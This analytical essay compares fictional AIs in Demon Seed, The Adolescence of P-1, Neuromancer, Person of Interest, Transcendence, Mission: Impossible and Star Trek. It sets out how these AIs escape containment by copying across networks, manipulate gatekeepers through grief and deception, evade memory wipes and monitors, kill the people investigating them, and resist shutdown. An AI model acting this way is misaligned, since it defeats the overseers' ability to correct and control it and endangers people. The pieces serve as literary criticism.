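| The ending | A last-minute rescue | Proteus is gone and the child lives | Susan disconnects Proteus and kills Shenk |

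Of the three, the 1973 novel is the most violent towards Susan. It explicitly describes repeated sexual assaults, some carried out through hypnotic suggestion, which Proteus reports as pleasurable for both of them. The Bedlam Files complains that Susan is defiant or submissive as the plot requires. The hypnosis gives Koontz an excuse for this inconsistency, but like the mind control in *The Invisible Boy*, it leaves little room for manipulation. Near the end, the narration blames humanity for quarrelling over race and philosophy while a greater threat, the machine, developed unnoticed.

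Jaffe and Hirson dropped most of this. Their Susan has a profession and a clear will, and Proteus has to argue with her because it cannot put her in a trance. The Bedlam Files finds the new Susan dull and regrets losing the strangeness of the book. But the second half of the film centers on whether she will agree, and her agreement means something only because this Susan is able to refuse.

In Koontz's rewrite, Proteus has a human host, Shenk, a prisoner it breaks out of jail and steers by remote control. It seldom lets him eat, wash or sleep. Mawr Gorshin describes him as hungry and exhausted, though The Bedlam Files calls him a reanimated corpse. Koontz removed the explicit assaults on Susan, but she is still forcibly impregnated with medical instruments, which The Bedlam Files overlooks when it says she comes through "unmolested".

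Susan wins her freedom in this version by deceit, which works because Proteus badly wants to believe that she likes it. After a four-week pregnancy, the child is growing in the incubator, and Proteus is about to transfer its mind into the child. Susan comes to the basement and pretends to have accepted Proteus as a companion. She has been studying the room, and she pulls the plugs out of the wall before Proteus can make Shenk stop her. The lights fail too, but she finds a surgical instrument in the dark from memory and cuts Shenk's throat. He knocks over the incubator as he falls. Forbin fooled Colossus in a similar way, though he won only some privacy.

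### The reader as gatekeeper

The rewritten novel opens after all this has happened. Proteus is back in the dark, without cameras or connections, and the whole book is its attempt to persuade Alex, its gatekeeper, to let it out. It calls itself his child, says he ought to love it, and compares its condition to being buried alive. It promises to end poverty, war, famine, disease and ageing if he restores its access to the world's data.

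Like Alex, readers of the novel have only Proteus's word for what happened in the house and must decide whether they would turn its power back on. Viewers of the film can see for themselves that Susan is terrified, while readers learn of her fear from Proteus, who remarks on how lovely it makes her look.

Proteus is unreliable when it defends its own actions. It says that it deplores violence, but admits that it used Shenk to hit Susan and claims that she provoked it. It loosens its control of Shenk so that he can murder Arling, then blames Shenk. At the end of one chapter it rages against the whole human race, and in the next it asks Alex to disregard the outburst as an error. It also claims to know from Susan's diary that Alex mistreated her during their marriage. Mawr Gorshin thinks this may be true, but warns that a jealous narrator has an obvious motive for inventing it.

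Proteus's pain is harder to judge. "I AM a cold dark place," it says in a line collected in Goodreads' *Demon Seed Quotes*. Mawr Gorshin asks whether Proteus feels this way or has picked the words most likely to persuade Alex. Both could be true, since a prisoner who exaggerates may still be suffering. Even someone who believed Proteus's account of its suffering would have good reason to keep it unplugged, because it has just described a killing and expects to be forgiven for it.

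Koontz makes it fairly easy to decide against releasing Proteus. A cleverer captive would not have mentioned the cleaver, but Proteus is too vain to notice how it sounds, and much of the book's comedy comes from that. Even so, a computer enthusiast lets it out in "Friend of Man and Woman", a short sequel that accompanies the audiobook. He switches Proteus back on, and it terrorises him.

### What Koontz meant to mock

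In *DEMON SEED From the Author*, Koontz (2010) recalls rereading the book about twenty-five years after writing it and deciding that it was "more a clever idea than it was a novel". Technology that had been advanced in 1973 was by then antique, and he rewrote every page. He told Publishers Weekly, which dates the reissue to 1996, that he revised his old books partly out of ego and that the originals were "not quite adequate" for readers paying full price.

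Koontz also added jokes to the second version. He says the first had none, and that the computer in the second is funny without knowing it because it is enormously intelligent but has no common sense. He calls it "the ultimate intellectual", in love with one big idea and willing to sacrifice any number of lives for a perfect future, and groups it with Marx, Freud, Lenin, Hitler and Mao. In this essay he calls the computer Prometheus, but in the novel that is the name of the project that produced it.

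Koontz's readers have tended to see another target. The Bedlam Files takes Proteus's monologues as a tiresome attempt to satirise how men think about women, and Mawr Gorshin regards the whole book as a criticism of male aggression. Much in the novel supports them. Proteus argues that it must be male, partly because 96 per cent of the scientists and mathematicians who worked on it were men. It tries to charm Susan with the voices of film stars, and it draws up a list of actresses and models who might replace her. The novel can have both targets, because a reformer who wants to save humanity and a man who thinks he knows what is good for a woman can both excuse themselves by saying that the other person will be grateful later.

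Koontz has his own grievance against intellectuals. He says that several critics called the film's premise ridiculous because it put a computer in a private house, when everyone knew that computers were huge and always would be. He doesn't name them. The Bedlam Files says the complaint was about the 1973 novel, but Koontz is describing the 1977 reviews of the film. The objection was weak even then. Popshifter cites the ECHO IV, a home computer that Westinghouse engineer Jim Sutherland built from surplus parts in 1966 to take over household chores. Reviewers could be forgiven for not having heard of one man's handmade machine, but the audience only has to believe that a leading computer scientist might have something similar.

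### Exploitation film or criticism of male control?

MGM sold *Demon Seed* as a sex film. The posters showed Christie on her back, partly clothed, and carried the claim that no woman had ever been "violated as profanely". Koontz says the studio started with a more elegant campaign but abandoned it after deciding that science fiction did not make money. The film, which opened some weeks before *Star Wars*, did mediocre business, although the paperback sold nearly two million copies in a year.

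Many reviewers in 1977 judged the film much as the posters had presented it. Rex Reed called it "pure trash" in the New York Daily News. Lawrence DeVine of The Philadelphia Inquirer suspected that the expensive effects served to set up a "kinky scene" with a famous actress. Gary Arnold of The Washington Post thought that Cammell had missed the satire of sexual bondage in his material and ended up celebrating something monstrous. Vincent Canby of The New York Times mostly found it silly. But Variety praised the direction and the script, and a San Francisco critic complained that the studio was foolishly selling an intelligent science fiction film as horror.

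Later writers have made the same charge. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Demon Seed* calls Susan's ordeal "calculatedly fetishistic", though it gives the film some credit for leaving its tasteless subtext in plain sight. The critic Danny Peary, quoted in Film Fanatic's *Demon Seed (1977)*, found the assault "ludicrous and appalling", though he praised Christie and liked the ending. The strongest evidence for the charge is the shower scene, in which Proteus, soon after entering the house, turns a security camera to watch Susan naked. Another page titled *Demon Seed (1977)*, from an online scholarly project on surveillance, notes that the scene adds nothing to the story and invites the audience to enjoy watching Susan along with the computer.

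Kimberly Lindbergs defends the film on TCM. She argues that the advertising bore little relation to the film, that much of the violence happens off screen, and that the film is disturbing because Christie makes Susan's suffering believable. Screen Slate's *Demon Seed* (2022) goes further, reading the film as a warning that men can use smart-home technology sold as protection to control women. The plot supports this reading. Alex designs the house and leaves it, but still decides through his machines who can open its doors. Susan has to live with the machines, though she never wanted them.

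Isaacson accepts most of that reading but argues that the film undermines it. She draws on the sociologist Judy Wajcman, who held that household technology tends to fix women in their traditional role instead of freeing them from it. For an hour the film shows this happening to Susan. But during the impregnation, romantic music plays, Susan looks calm and even dreamy, and the film shows a long display of coloured light instead of what Proteus is doing to her. Another reviewer on TCM, Paul Sherman, also noticed "a hint of a smile" on her face afterwards. He considers an earlier scene, in which Proteus binds Susan to a table and examines her, to be in effect the film's "rape scene", though he adds that no literal rape takes place there. The term fits the impregnation at least as well, since Susan has agreed to it only under threat.

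Isaacson sees the ending as completing the reversal. Alex protects the child from Susan, the broken family has a daughter again, and the last shot fills the girl's eye with the same cosmic imagery. Isaacson draws on the French critic Roland Barthes, who described how advertisers admit a product's faults to make people accept it. In her reading, the film similarly shows how cruel the automated house is, then presents the result as wonderful.

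McKenzie treats the film's morality as a more open question. People in the film kill laboratory apes to cure a human disease and would destroy sea life to get metal, so she asks why a machine that thinks itself superior should not use a woman in the same way. She finds the final scene ambiguous because Susan looks on perplexed while Alex cradles the girl. This is a fair account of the film's moral puzzle, but it supports Isaacson's point, because Susan has become one side of a comparison between species. Empire's *Demon Seed Review* calls the same ending "surprisingly upbeat and moving", which suggests that at least some viewers felt the wonder Isaacson objects to.

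The exploitation charge fits the shower scene and the advertising better than it fits the film as a whole. Isaacson explains more of the film than Lindbergs or the hostile reviewers do, but her argument applies much less to the 1997 novel. There Susan ends the captivity herself and no husband arrives to overrule her, though readers hear about it only from Proteus, who calls her a "bitch" for it.

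## How do fictional AIs escape through computer networks?

An AI can escape from a building by copying itself to another computer. The copy has the same instructions and memories, so the program carries on after its guards switch off the original. To stop it, they would have to find every copy, and some may be on computers they do not own. Proteus IV never copies itself, so its owners can end it by shutting down a single machine.

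Network escape also has limits, which give these stories much of their plot. A program can travel only where there is a connection. It needs enough memory to run, and people have to power the computers, repair them and not wipe them. An escaped program may depend on people more than it did before, because it now relies on strangers who don't know it exists. David Gerrold's VIRUS moved between computers by telephone in 1972, but it had no mind to preserve. Five years later, Thomas J. Ryan wrote a novel about a program that had a mind to preserve.

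### The student's program

Ryan was a computer troubleshooter, and in *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) he explains the break-ins in detail. Gregory Burgess, a liberal arts student at the University of Waterloo, discovers the university's IBM System/360 mainframe in 1974 and becomes obsessed with taking over the supervisor, the program that controls all the others. Donald Byrd, a computing specialist at Indiana University, explained in Byte (1981) that Gregory has to get his program's status word set to zero so that the hardware will treat his program as the supervisor. Kirkus Reviews (1977) compared this kind of access to getting into a bank vault, and P-1 to a passkey for every bank in town.

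Gregory looks for ways in using a learning method that a friend remembers from *Scientific American*. The British researcher Donald Michie had taught a set of matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. Each box represents a position in the game and holds beads whose colours represent possible moves. The operator shakes the box, draws a bead and makes that move. After a loss he removes the beads drawn for the losing moves, and after a win he adds more of the winning colours, so the bad moves gradually disappear. Gregory applies the same principle to breaking into computers. His program tries one subroutine after another and replaces those that fail from a stock of alternatives that fills almost four reels of magnetic tape, which Byrd put at about 800,000 lines.

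The university catches Gregory and expels him. He rents time on commercial computers and writes a more ambitious program, The System, with two goals. The first is to acquire storage by learning to get into other computers over their communication lines and taking as much memory as it can without interrupting the owners' work. The second is to avoid detection, and Gregory intends the program to "delete itself entirely in the interest of the host's operation" if necessary. On each new computer, it sets up an area of memory called P-1, short for "Privileged One", and installs itself there with everything it has learned so far. It also has a routine that works out what any block of machine code does, and another that writes new code for a given job.

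Gregory starts The System on 14 September 1974. It controls 114 systems after two days according to Byrd, or after one according to Kirkus Reviews. Gregory gets scared and sends a routine to destroy it. The routine fails, but The System, which he has told to avoid detection, stops answering him, and he assumes it is gone.

### Hunger, fear and the computer P-1 cannot enter

The program, which comes to be known as P-1, controls 7,700 systems by the time it begins recording its own decisions. It has entered the telephone exchanges and identified two dangers to itself, power failures and people. Then it learns of Pi-Delta, a secret government installation in West Virginia with three linked mainframes that can run for long periods without outside help. Pi-Delta would protect P-1 from both dangers, but its security procedures prevent P-1 from taking control, and the attempt leads military investigators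 to start tracking the program.

P-1 therefore looks for Gregory, who now works as a programmer in the United States. His employer's mainframe stops working and prints CALL GREGORY, according to the blog post *Book Review*. Gregory thinks somebody at a distant terminal is playing a joke until he types the status command he wrote as a student. The reply lists 20,195 systems with a total of 5,805 megabytes of memory, or about 0.29 megabytes each, so no single computer could hold much of P-1.

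P-1 tells Gregory that its search for storage was enough like hunger, and its avoidance of detection enough like fear, for a conscious mind to start developing. The memory it captured gave that mind room to grow. Gregory never told P-1 to stay alive, but a program that gathers resources and stays hidden well, as he instructed, will be hard to kill whether or not it cares about living. Survival began as an instrumental goal, and P-1 came to want it as an end in itself. Gregory's one safeguard, the instruction to delete itself for the host's sake, does not last. In a table comparing P-1 with another fictional computer, Byrd notes that P-1 overrides its program in 48 hours.

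P-1 wants Gregory to help it obtain Crysto, an experimental cryogenic memory invented by a Dr Wilfred Hundley, and gives him grant money to work on the project full time. Gregory and his wife, Linda, set up a company and bring in Hundley to build a four-gigabyte unit, which was enormous for the 1970s. P-1 says its whole networked program could fit inside. This may be true even though the captured computers have 5,805 megabytes of memory in total, because P-1 uses only what their owners can spare. It also keeps a copy of its code on every machine, and the new unit would need only one copy.

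Gregory never has to let P-1 out. The program needs somebody to register a company, hire a scientist and take delivery of parts, and Gregory does this for money and interesting work, and because he created P-1. Kirkus Reviews called him "likably amoral". He and the experts at Pi-Delta realise too late that P-1 wants far more than to serve its creator. Even P-1's most impressive physical feat, switching its own hardware off and on again, depends on an engineering change that somebody installed in November 1976.

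A navy investigator named Burke works out that the intruder at Pi-Delta is a program and traces it to Gregory. Under threat of prison, Gregory and Hundley go to the installation and persuade P-1 to serve as its security monitor. P-1 thus gets in by invitation, to guard the installation against other intruders.

P-1 compiles personality profiles of everyone it deals with, and it concludes from Burke's that he is dangerous. It cannot harm him directly, so it alters the display on a flight controller's screen. The controller, unaware that the information is false, gives instructions based on it, and Burke's plane crashes. P-1 needs the controller to trust his equipment, but it does not need anyone's sympathy or consent.

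The military decides that P-1 is unstable and attacks the building. P-1 tries to send itself away over microwave links, but the attackers notice and destroy the antennas. P-1 has planted explosives around the building in case of an attack, and it begins to use them until the people inside persuade it to save lives by letting the soldiers in. The soldiers start laying charges in the computer room and kill Gregory when he tries to stop them. P-1 then sets off the rest of its explosives and destroys everything. Months later, Linda goes to the computer laboratory at Waterloo and types "p 1" on a terminal. As she is leaving, it prints "OOLCAY ITAY", which is Pig Latin for "cool it".

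P-1 gathers itself into one secure building, which makes it a target an army can attack. It survives because of the scattered machines it had thought inadequate.

### Could P-1 have taught itself to talk?

Byrd did not find P-1's education believable. When the program escapes, it knows no English and nothing about the world, yet it writes like an educated adult by the time it contacts Gregory. It has supposedly read the complete works of Shakespeare, Conan Doyle and Faulkner, and it reads three newspapers a day from the files used for computer typesetting. Byrd objected that a program could look up every word of a sentence in a dictionary and be no closer to understanding it, as programmers had discovered in early work on machine translation. In 1981, nobody was close to writing a program that understood English as well as a third grader.

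P-1's size did not impress him either. He estimated that it had about 250 times the power of the CYBER 205, the largest and fastest computer at the time, and he thought it made no difference if he was wrong by a factor of ten. His example was a computer that plays perfect chess by examining every possible continuation. Examining all of the roughly 10<sup>120</sup> continuations would take the CYBER 205 at least 10<sup>105</sup> years. A machine 250 times faster would still need about 4 × 10<sup>102</sup> years.

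Byrd also objected that the matchbox method works for noughts and crosses and little else, though he granted that Ryan uses it only to speed up the search for break-in techniques. He was harsher about the routine generator, which Ryan credits with creativity. Byrd doubted that anyone could put creativity in a module. He borrowed an example from Douglas Hofstadter, whose computer slowed to a crawl when about 35 people used it at once. Hofstadter joked that the programmers should find the number 35 in the operating system and change it to 60, but the number was not stored anywhere. It resulted from how the whole system worked, and Byrd thought judgement and creativity did too.

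He suggested that Ryan could have fixed this by setting the story in the 1990s, inventing an IBM 390 and making Gregory a genius, without changing anything else.

Byrd's argument about reading has held up worst. Large language models have since learned fluent English mainly from text, with no teacher to explain what the words mean. But they needed far more computing power than P-1 has, even on Byrd's generous estimate. He was right that a program in 1976 could not have learned English this way, and one in the 1990s could not have either, but scale turned out to matter more than he expected.

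Byrd preferred James Hogan's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979), in which experts deliberately give a computer system called Spartacus a survival instinct. They install it on a space station, where it can't harm Earth, and attack it to test whether people could always regain control. As a last resort they can knock out its power source, but Spartacus arranges for the humans to die with it if they do. The fighting stops only when people and machine must cooperate to save the station. Hogan knew more about AI research than Ryan did, and Spartacus learns at a more believable pace. Ryan's idea about motives was more original, because the machine in his novel develops a survival instinct that nobody installed.

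### Wintermute and the password it cannot know

Wintermute, in William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), would like to grow, but the law and its hardware prevent it. A police agency called the Turing Registry wipes any AI that starts making itself smarter. Angry Bear's *Neuromancer* (2025) quotes a passage in which the Dixie Flatline, a recording of a dead hacker, explains that every AI has "an electro-magnetic shotgun wired to its forehead". Ownership also restricts Wintermute. It has Swiss citizenship, but the wealthy Tessier-Ashpool family owns its software and mainframe. The Flatline jokes about this arrangement in a line recorded in The Mind is Metaphor's *Like, I own your brain and what you know*.

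The family planned Wintermute as one half of a larger mind. The other half is a separate AI called Neuromancer, and to join the two, someone must speak a password at a terminal in Villa Straylight, the family's home in orbit. Wintermute's hardware prevents it from knowing the password, and it could not use the word even if somebody told it, so it needs a person to go there and say it.

Wintermute begins with Colonel Willis Corto, who has lost his mind and is the only survivor of a military raid that his own government had expected to fail. It builds a new personality, Armitage, on top of Corto's damaged one and uses Armitage to recruit the others. Case is a hacker whose former employers damaged his nervous system so that he could no longer connect to cyberspace, the shared virtual space where hackers work. Armitage pays for a cure, but also has a slow poison put in Case's body that only Armitage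 can have removed. Molly, a mercenary, joins for the money. Armitage doesn't know that Wintermute created him, and Case and Molly don't know at first that they are working for an AI.

When Wintermute wants to speak to Case directly, it calls the public telephones in a hotel lobby, and each one rings once as he walks past. It can call any telephone in the building, but someone has to answer before it can speak.

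Wintermute manipulates many people, and some prove unreliable. During the raid on the villa, Armitage's personality collapses and he becomes Corto again, believing he is still on his old mission. When he climbs into a lifeboat, Wintermute kills him by jamming the hatch open. The team has hired Peter Riviera, an illusionist, to win over Lady 3Jane, the one family member awake in the villa, but he joins her instead.

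Neuromancer tries to prevent the merger by trapping Case in a simulated world, on a grey beach with a copy of his murdered girlfriend, Linda Lee, and urging him to stay with her. Like Proteus when it reminds Susan of her daughter, Neuromancer manipulates through grief, but its aim is to prevent an AI's escape. Case refuses, gets out and describes the beach to 3Jane. She recognises it as the place where her mother worked out her philosophy, and the description brings her over to his side. Wintermute has brought together the money, the poison and the military software that breaks through Neuromancer's defences, but Molly and Case do the last of the persuading, putting pressure on 3Jane before she speaks the password.

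Wintermute's motive comes from its maker. Pasanek's *Wintermute was hive mind, decision maker, effecting change in the world outside* (2015) includes the passage near the end in which Case reflects that 3Jane's mother, Marie-France, must have built into Wintermute the compulsion to get free. Unlike P-1, which developed a wish nobody gave it, Wintermute carries out a plan its designer hid from the law, so the Turing police are wrong to watch only for an AI that decides on its own to improve itself.

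The merged mind keeps its bargains, so Case is freed of the poison and paid. It tells him that it now spans all of cyberspace and has found an old transmission from Alpha Centauri. It spreads through the network only in the last pages, and Gibson says almost nothing about what it will do there.

### An office full of typists

In the television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016), Harold Finch built the Machine for the US government to predict violence. It is connected to nearly every camera and telephone in New York, and it reports the people involved by their Social Security numbers. In the 2013 episode "Zero Day", Finch admits that he programmed it to erase its memories and identity every midnight and start again 1.618 seconds later. MetaFilter's *Person of Interest* (2024) recounts his reasons. Finch believed the world "didn't need a person to protect it. It needed a machine", but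 the Machine had attached itself to him as a child does to a parent and had altered its own code to look after him.

The Machine gets around the rule by storing its memory on paper. It invents a businessman, Ernest Thornhill, and runs a data-entry company in his name. Each day it prints its memory as pages of code, and the next day the employees type them back in. Finch goes to the office undercover and sees only gibberish on old dot-matrix printouts. The midnight command can erase the memory stored in the Machine but not the printouts, though the Machine depends on people to re-enter them.

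Thornhill, a person the Machine invented, has existed for six months. He opened a bank account with one penny and turned it into $20 million. None of his workers has met him. His only photograph is a composite of three others, and his last email came from a park where the security cameras show nobody. Finch had taken precautions to keep the Machine from being creative enough to invent a person, and he is slow to accept that it has done so.

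Thornhill also buys payphone companies, for a different reason. A computer virus is about to crash the Machine, which will then restart and call a payphone. Whoever answers will have complete control of the Machine for 24 hours, and a hostile company called Decima wants to take that call. Finch guesses that the Machine needed a human name to meet the residency requirement for owning a payphone.

The typists are paid for dull work, so this is one of the gentlest deceptions in these stories, but it still does harm. Decima believes Thornhill is real and sends a drone to destroy the car hired to collect him from the airport, which puts the driver in hospital. Finch's rule does harm too. Root, a hacker who wants to free the Machine, argues that the endless loss and reloading has crippled it. Mark Watches' *'Person of Interest': S02E21* says Finch was in effect killing it every day. Viewers have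 reason to agree, since the Machine is still doing its job. According to the Person of Interest Wiki, it tries to contact Finch after discovering that Carter, a detective who works with him, is in danger, but Root hurries him away before he can pick up the telephone.

Finch leads Root to a telephone where she can take the midnight call, and secretly routes the call to his partner, John Reese, as well. In the next episode they reach the government site where the Machine's hardware should be and find the room empty. The Machine, which is so large that it needs people to move it, has had its hardware shipped elsewhere.

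### A husband who asks to go online

In Wally Pfister's film *Transcendence* (2014), the machine gets its network connection by asking someone who has strong reason to agree. Will Caster, an AI researcher, is dying after an anti-technology group called RIFT shoots him with a radioactive bullet. His wife, Evelyn, and their friend Max Waters copy his mind into a computer. After his body dies, a voice from the computer speaks to them as Will and soon asks for more power and an internet connection.

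Max is alarmed that the request comes so quickly. He doubts that the voice is Will and wants to shut the computer down. But Evelyn, the gatekeeper, is mourning Will, her husband, and Max is asking her to let him die a second time. She throws Max out and connects the computer by satellite just before RIFT arrives to destroy it.

Whether this is manipulation depends on whether the program is Will. If it is, a sick man has asked his wife for help and told her the truth, but if it is something else with Will's memories, it has used a widow's grief to escape. No test could settle this for Evelyn, because a good enough copy would know everything she could ask about and would answer as Will would. When Joseph Tagger, an older colleague, asks the uploaded Will to prove that he is self-aware, Will asks whether Tagger can prove the same of himself. An earlier AI that the couple built had given Tagger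 the same answer, so he learns very little from it.

Once online, Will makes a fortune on the financial markets, and Evelyn uses it to build an underground data centre in a desert town called Brightwood. Over the next two years he develops tiny machines that cure the sick and the disabled, but also let him speak and act through them. When Evelyn discovers that he has been monitoring her body chemistry to learn what she feels, she leaves him and agrees to carry a virus that will destroy him.

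Evelyn returns to find that Will has grown a new human body like his old one. Government forces and RIFT attack, fatally wounding her, and RIFT threatens to kill Max unless Will uploads the virus. Will has enough power left to heal Evelyn or upload the virus, but not both. She asks him to save Max, and he does. Before she dies, Evelyn decides that the AI has been Will all along. They die together, and computer networks fail all over the world.

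The sacrifice is the best evidence that she is right, because a machine that cared only about its own survival would have let Max die. But Pfister hides Will's thoughts for most of the film, and a stranger with Will's memories might also have his affection for Max. In the last scene, Max finds a few of the tiny machines still working in the couple's garden, where a copper screen has protected them from the virus, so some part of Will, or of the stranger with his memories, may have survived.

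The program in Pfister's film goes online early. Ryan's program also gets loose near the beginning of his book, but Ryan had to explain communication lines and status words first. Pfister needs only a satellite dish and a progress bar, because his audience knows what the internet is and can guess what a clever program might do with it. He can then spend the rest of the film on the consequences. In a film released a year later, Ultron flees into the internet almost as soon as he wakes.

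### Luring the Entity back into a box

The AI in *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025), called the Entity, has already escaped when the film begins. It came from a cyberweapon, and in the previous film, *Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023), it tricks the crew of the Russian submarine *Sevastopol* into sinking themselves with their own torpedo. It has since spread through the world's networks, where it falsifies information so thoroughly that governments no longer trust their own screens. It can also imitate people. In Venice, it copies the voice of Benji Dunn, a member of secret agent Ethan Hunt's team, and sends Ethan the wrong way through the streets.

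In the second film, the Entity is taking control of the nuclear arsenals one country at a time and means to use them. This would destroy the networks it lives in, so it needs somewhere to survive the war. It has chosen a secure digital vault in South Africa, which is cut off from outside connections, and it tells Ethan to get it in. Like P-1, the Entity can go wherever there is a network, but the safest place for it has no connection.

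Ethan's team uses this need to trap the Entity. Ethan dives to the wrecked submarine to recover the Entity's original source code. Luther Stickell, the team's computer expert, writes a program called the poison pill, which is meant to work with that code and force the Entity into a removable drive in the vault. Grace, a professional pickpocket, must then pull out the drive within a fraction of a second, before the Entity can leave.

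Most earlier stories begin with the machine already in a box, but in this plan people have to lure it into one by deceiving it about which place is safe. The film's plot depends on the unusually hopeful assumption that a program on computers everywhere would move to the drive and leave no working copy behind, whereas P-1 left one at Waterloo.

Grace pulls the drive in time, and no missiles are launched. In London she hands the drive to Ethan, who walks away into the crowd as the Entity's only gatekeeper.

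## How does Star Trek's Moriarty deceive his captors from inside a simulation?

In *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, Captain Jean-Luc Picard and his crew trap Professor James Moriarty, an artificial mind, in a small memory device, thirty-two years before Ethan Hunt's team does the same to the Entity. The computer of the starship *Enterprise* created Moriarty, the enemy of Sherlock Holmes, as a character in a game. Moriarty has just fooled Picard by surrounding him with a simulated copy of the ship, and Picard fools him in return with another. Both tricks use a nested simulation, a simulated world running inside another, so that anyone who leaves the inner world thinks he has reached reality.

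### A request for a worthy opponent

The simulations run on the holodeck, a room where the crew relax among projections of light and energy that feel solid. Users control a program by speaking to the computer or by calling up an arch with a control panel. Holodeck objects cannot survive outside the room, and simulated characters do not normally notice the arch or suspect that the ship exists.

In "Elementary, Dear Data" (1988), the android Data plays Holmes on the holodeck, with the ship's engineer, Geordi La Forge, as Watson. Data has memorised every Holmes story and solves the case almost at once, so La Forge walks out. According to Fandom's summary, the ship's doctor, Katherine Pulaski, then claims that Data could never solve a Holmes mystery he had not read. Data asks the computer for a new mystery, but it only combines pieces of the old stories, which he recognises. La Forge then asks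 it for an opponent "capable of defeating Data".

La Forge asks the ship's computer for an opponent worthy of Data, when he should have said Holmes. Data is a real android, and as Reactor explains, the computer had to make Moriarty sentient to be a match for him. The computer also gives Moriarty access to its own systems and overrides the controls that would let the crew end the program. The bridge crew detect a power surge, but it passes and nobody investigates. La Forge later blames himself for getting one word wrong, but the worse mistake was letting a game reach the ship's controls, which a viewer in MetaFilter's *Star Trek* (2021) compares to wiring an airliner's seat-back entertainment into its flight systems.

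Moriarty sees La Forge summon the holodeck's arch, repeats the command himself, and starts questioning the computer. He kidnaps Pulaski, offers her tea and scones, and gently presses her for information. When Data and La Forge track him to his laboratory, he hands Data a drawing of the *Enterprise*, which a character from Victorian London should know nothing about. He then builds a device that makes the real ship lurch. The first officer, William Riker, suggests destroying the holodeck characters, but that could kill Pulaski, so Picard goes in to talk.

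Moriarty asks to go on existing. Picard replies that Moriarty is only a projection and cannot live outside the holodeck. Moriarty asks whether Data is alive, and argues that he himself must be alive because he thinks. Picard accepts this but still has no way to bring him out. Moriarty then frees Pulaski and gives up control of the ship, and Picard promises to keep his program in storage while the Federation, the union of planets that the *Enterprise* serves, looks for a way.

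In an ending that the producers filmed and then cut, Picard lies to Moriarty by telling him he can't leave the holodeck. Picard has realised that he could, because the drawing survived when Data carried it out. According to Fandom, *Star Trek*'s creator, Gene Roddenberry, removed this ending because it made Picard look deceitful, while the producer Maurice Hurley thought it made him look clever. In the broadcast version, nobody explains how the drawing survived, and Picard believes what he tells Moriarty.

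### The false Enterprise

A dispute with Arthur Conan Doyle's estate kept Moriarty off the screen until "Ship in a Bottle" (1993), and four years have also passed in the story. Data and La Forge are playing Holmes again when they notice that a character who should be left-handed is using his right hand. They call in an engineer, Reginald Barclay, who opens a protected file and meets Moriarty. Moriarty tells him that he had "brief terrifying periods of consciousness, disembodied, without substance" while in storage (dialogue quoted on MetaFilter), although everyone had assumed that a stored program feels nothing. He demands to see Picard. Barclay puts him back into storage and leaves, and Moriarty reappears on his own.

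In Reactor's *Star Trek* (2012), Keith DeCandido recounts how Picard comes to the holodeck with Data and Barclay and tells Moriarty that the Federation's finest minds have worked on the problem without success. Moriarty doesn't believe him and insists that his consciousness will keep him alive outside. Picard tosses a book through the open door, and it vanishes, but Moriarty walks through and stays whole. Beverly Crusher, the ship's doctor, finds that he is human, and La Forge confirms that his molecules are holding together.

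None of them has left the holodeck. The corridor, the doctor and this La Forge are all part of a program that Moriarty controls. The book makes the trick more convincing, because Picard sees it vanish outside the holodeck door just before Moriarty appears to walk out safely. After that, Picard can check Moriarty's story only with simulated people and instruments, so every check supports it.

Moriarty next asks Picard to bring out Countess Regina Bartholomew, a character written as the love of his life, and to make her conscious as he is. Picard refuses because he doesn't understand how Moriarty became conscious or how he is surviving, and he calls the moral and ethical implications "overwhelming" (quoted in Britt, *The Trek's Afoot*). Moriarty then locks the crew out of the ship's controls. The *Enterprise* has come to observe two planets colliding, and the collision will destroy the ship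 in five hours unless someone moves it.

In response to the demand, Data and Barclay look for a way to bring a holodeck character into the real world. They think Moriarty has already left the holodeck and that they are doing this for Regina, but they are working on his own escape. Data proposes using the transporter, the machine that beams people and objects from place to place. They test it on a holodeck chair, which falls apart when it arrives.

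Moriarty also uses the lockout to get Picard's secret code. Picard speaks it to the computer to regain command, but the computer is part of the simulation, so he regains nothing and Moriarty learns the code. A fake banking website steals passwords in the same way. In *Neuromancer*, Wintermute also needs a human to say a word for it, but unlike Picard, 3Jane knows what she is doing.

Data works out the deception too late. He finds the transporter's log of the failed test empty, then notices La Forge using a handheld computer with his left hand. He throws La Forge something, and La Forge catches it with the same hand. The real La Forge is right-handed, and the holodeck has reversed him as it reversed the character in the Holmes story. Data tells Picard that Moriarty never left the holodeck and adds, "Neither did we" (TrekCore, *Episode Quotes*). By then Moriarty has used the code to take over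 the real ship, and he orders Riker to transport him and Regina out.

DeCandido objects that Data could see through holodeck illusions in the first episode of the series and should have noticed this one sooner. Otherwise he finds the clues fair. La Forge is oddly quiet in a discussion about engineering, and the episode has no exterior shots of the ship from when the three men enter the holodeck until Moriarty contacts the real bridge.

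### The second false ship

Picard, Data and Barclay are now prisoners on Moriarty's false ship, but it has a working holodeck. Picard uses it to build a second false *Enterprise* inside the first. He then tells Regina that the transporter could bring holodeck matter into the real world if the crew adjusted its Heisenberg compensators. He says he will order this only if Moriarty returns control of the real ship.

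Moriarty hears about the method and decides to use it without giving Picard what he asked for in return. He calls Riker and orders the adjustment, but the Riker who answers is part of Picard's simulation. The couple appear in a transporter room, and Moriarty demands a shuttlecraft so that they can explore the galaxy. Once they are on their way, he gives back control of the real ship. Picard ends the simulation of the shuttle bay and then the simulation of the ship around it, which leaves him and his officers standing on the real holodeck.

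The writers themselves lost track of the worlds and drew diagrams during breaks, according to MetaFilter. There are three levels:

| Level | Where it runs | Who mistakes it for the real ship |
|---|---|---|
| The real *Enterprise* | It is the physical ship, with the real Riker and La Forge aboard | Nobody |
| Moriarty's false *Enterprise* | On the real holodeck | Picard, Data and Barclay, until Data notices La Forge's left hand |
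| Picard's false *Enterprise* | On the simulated holodeck aboard Moriarty's false ship | Moriarty and Regina, who never learn the truth |

Moriarty thinks the transporter has taken him into the real world, but it has moved him into the deepest simulation. He falls for this even though he has just played the same trick himself. He wants the method to work, and because he obtained it against Picard's wishes, he has less reason to suspect that Picard planted it. He also faces the same problem his captors had, since everything he could use to test whether the new ship is real is part of the simulation.

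Barclay removes the memory module from the holodeck while the program is still running and plugs it into a device with enough memory to give the couple a lifetime of adventures. Picard remarks that the crew's own world might be a simulation in a box on somebody's table. When the others have gone, Barclay says, "Computer, end program," and is relieved when nothing happens. This doesn't prove much, because a captor who controlled the simulation could have told the computer to ignore him. In a later story by Stuart Armstrong, an AI uses this uncertainty to threaten its guard by telling him it will simulate copies of him.

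### Is the ending humane?

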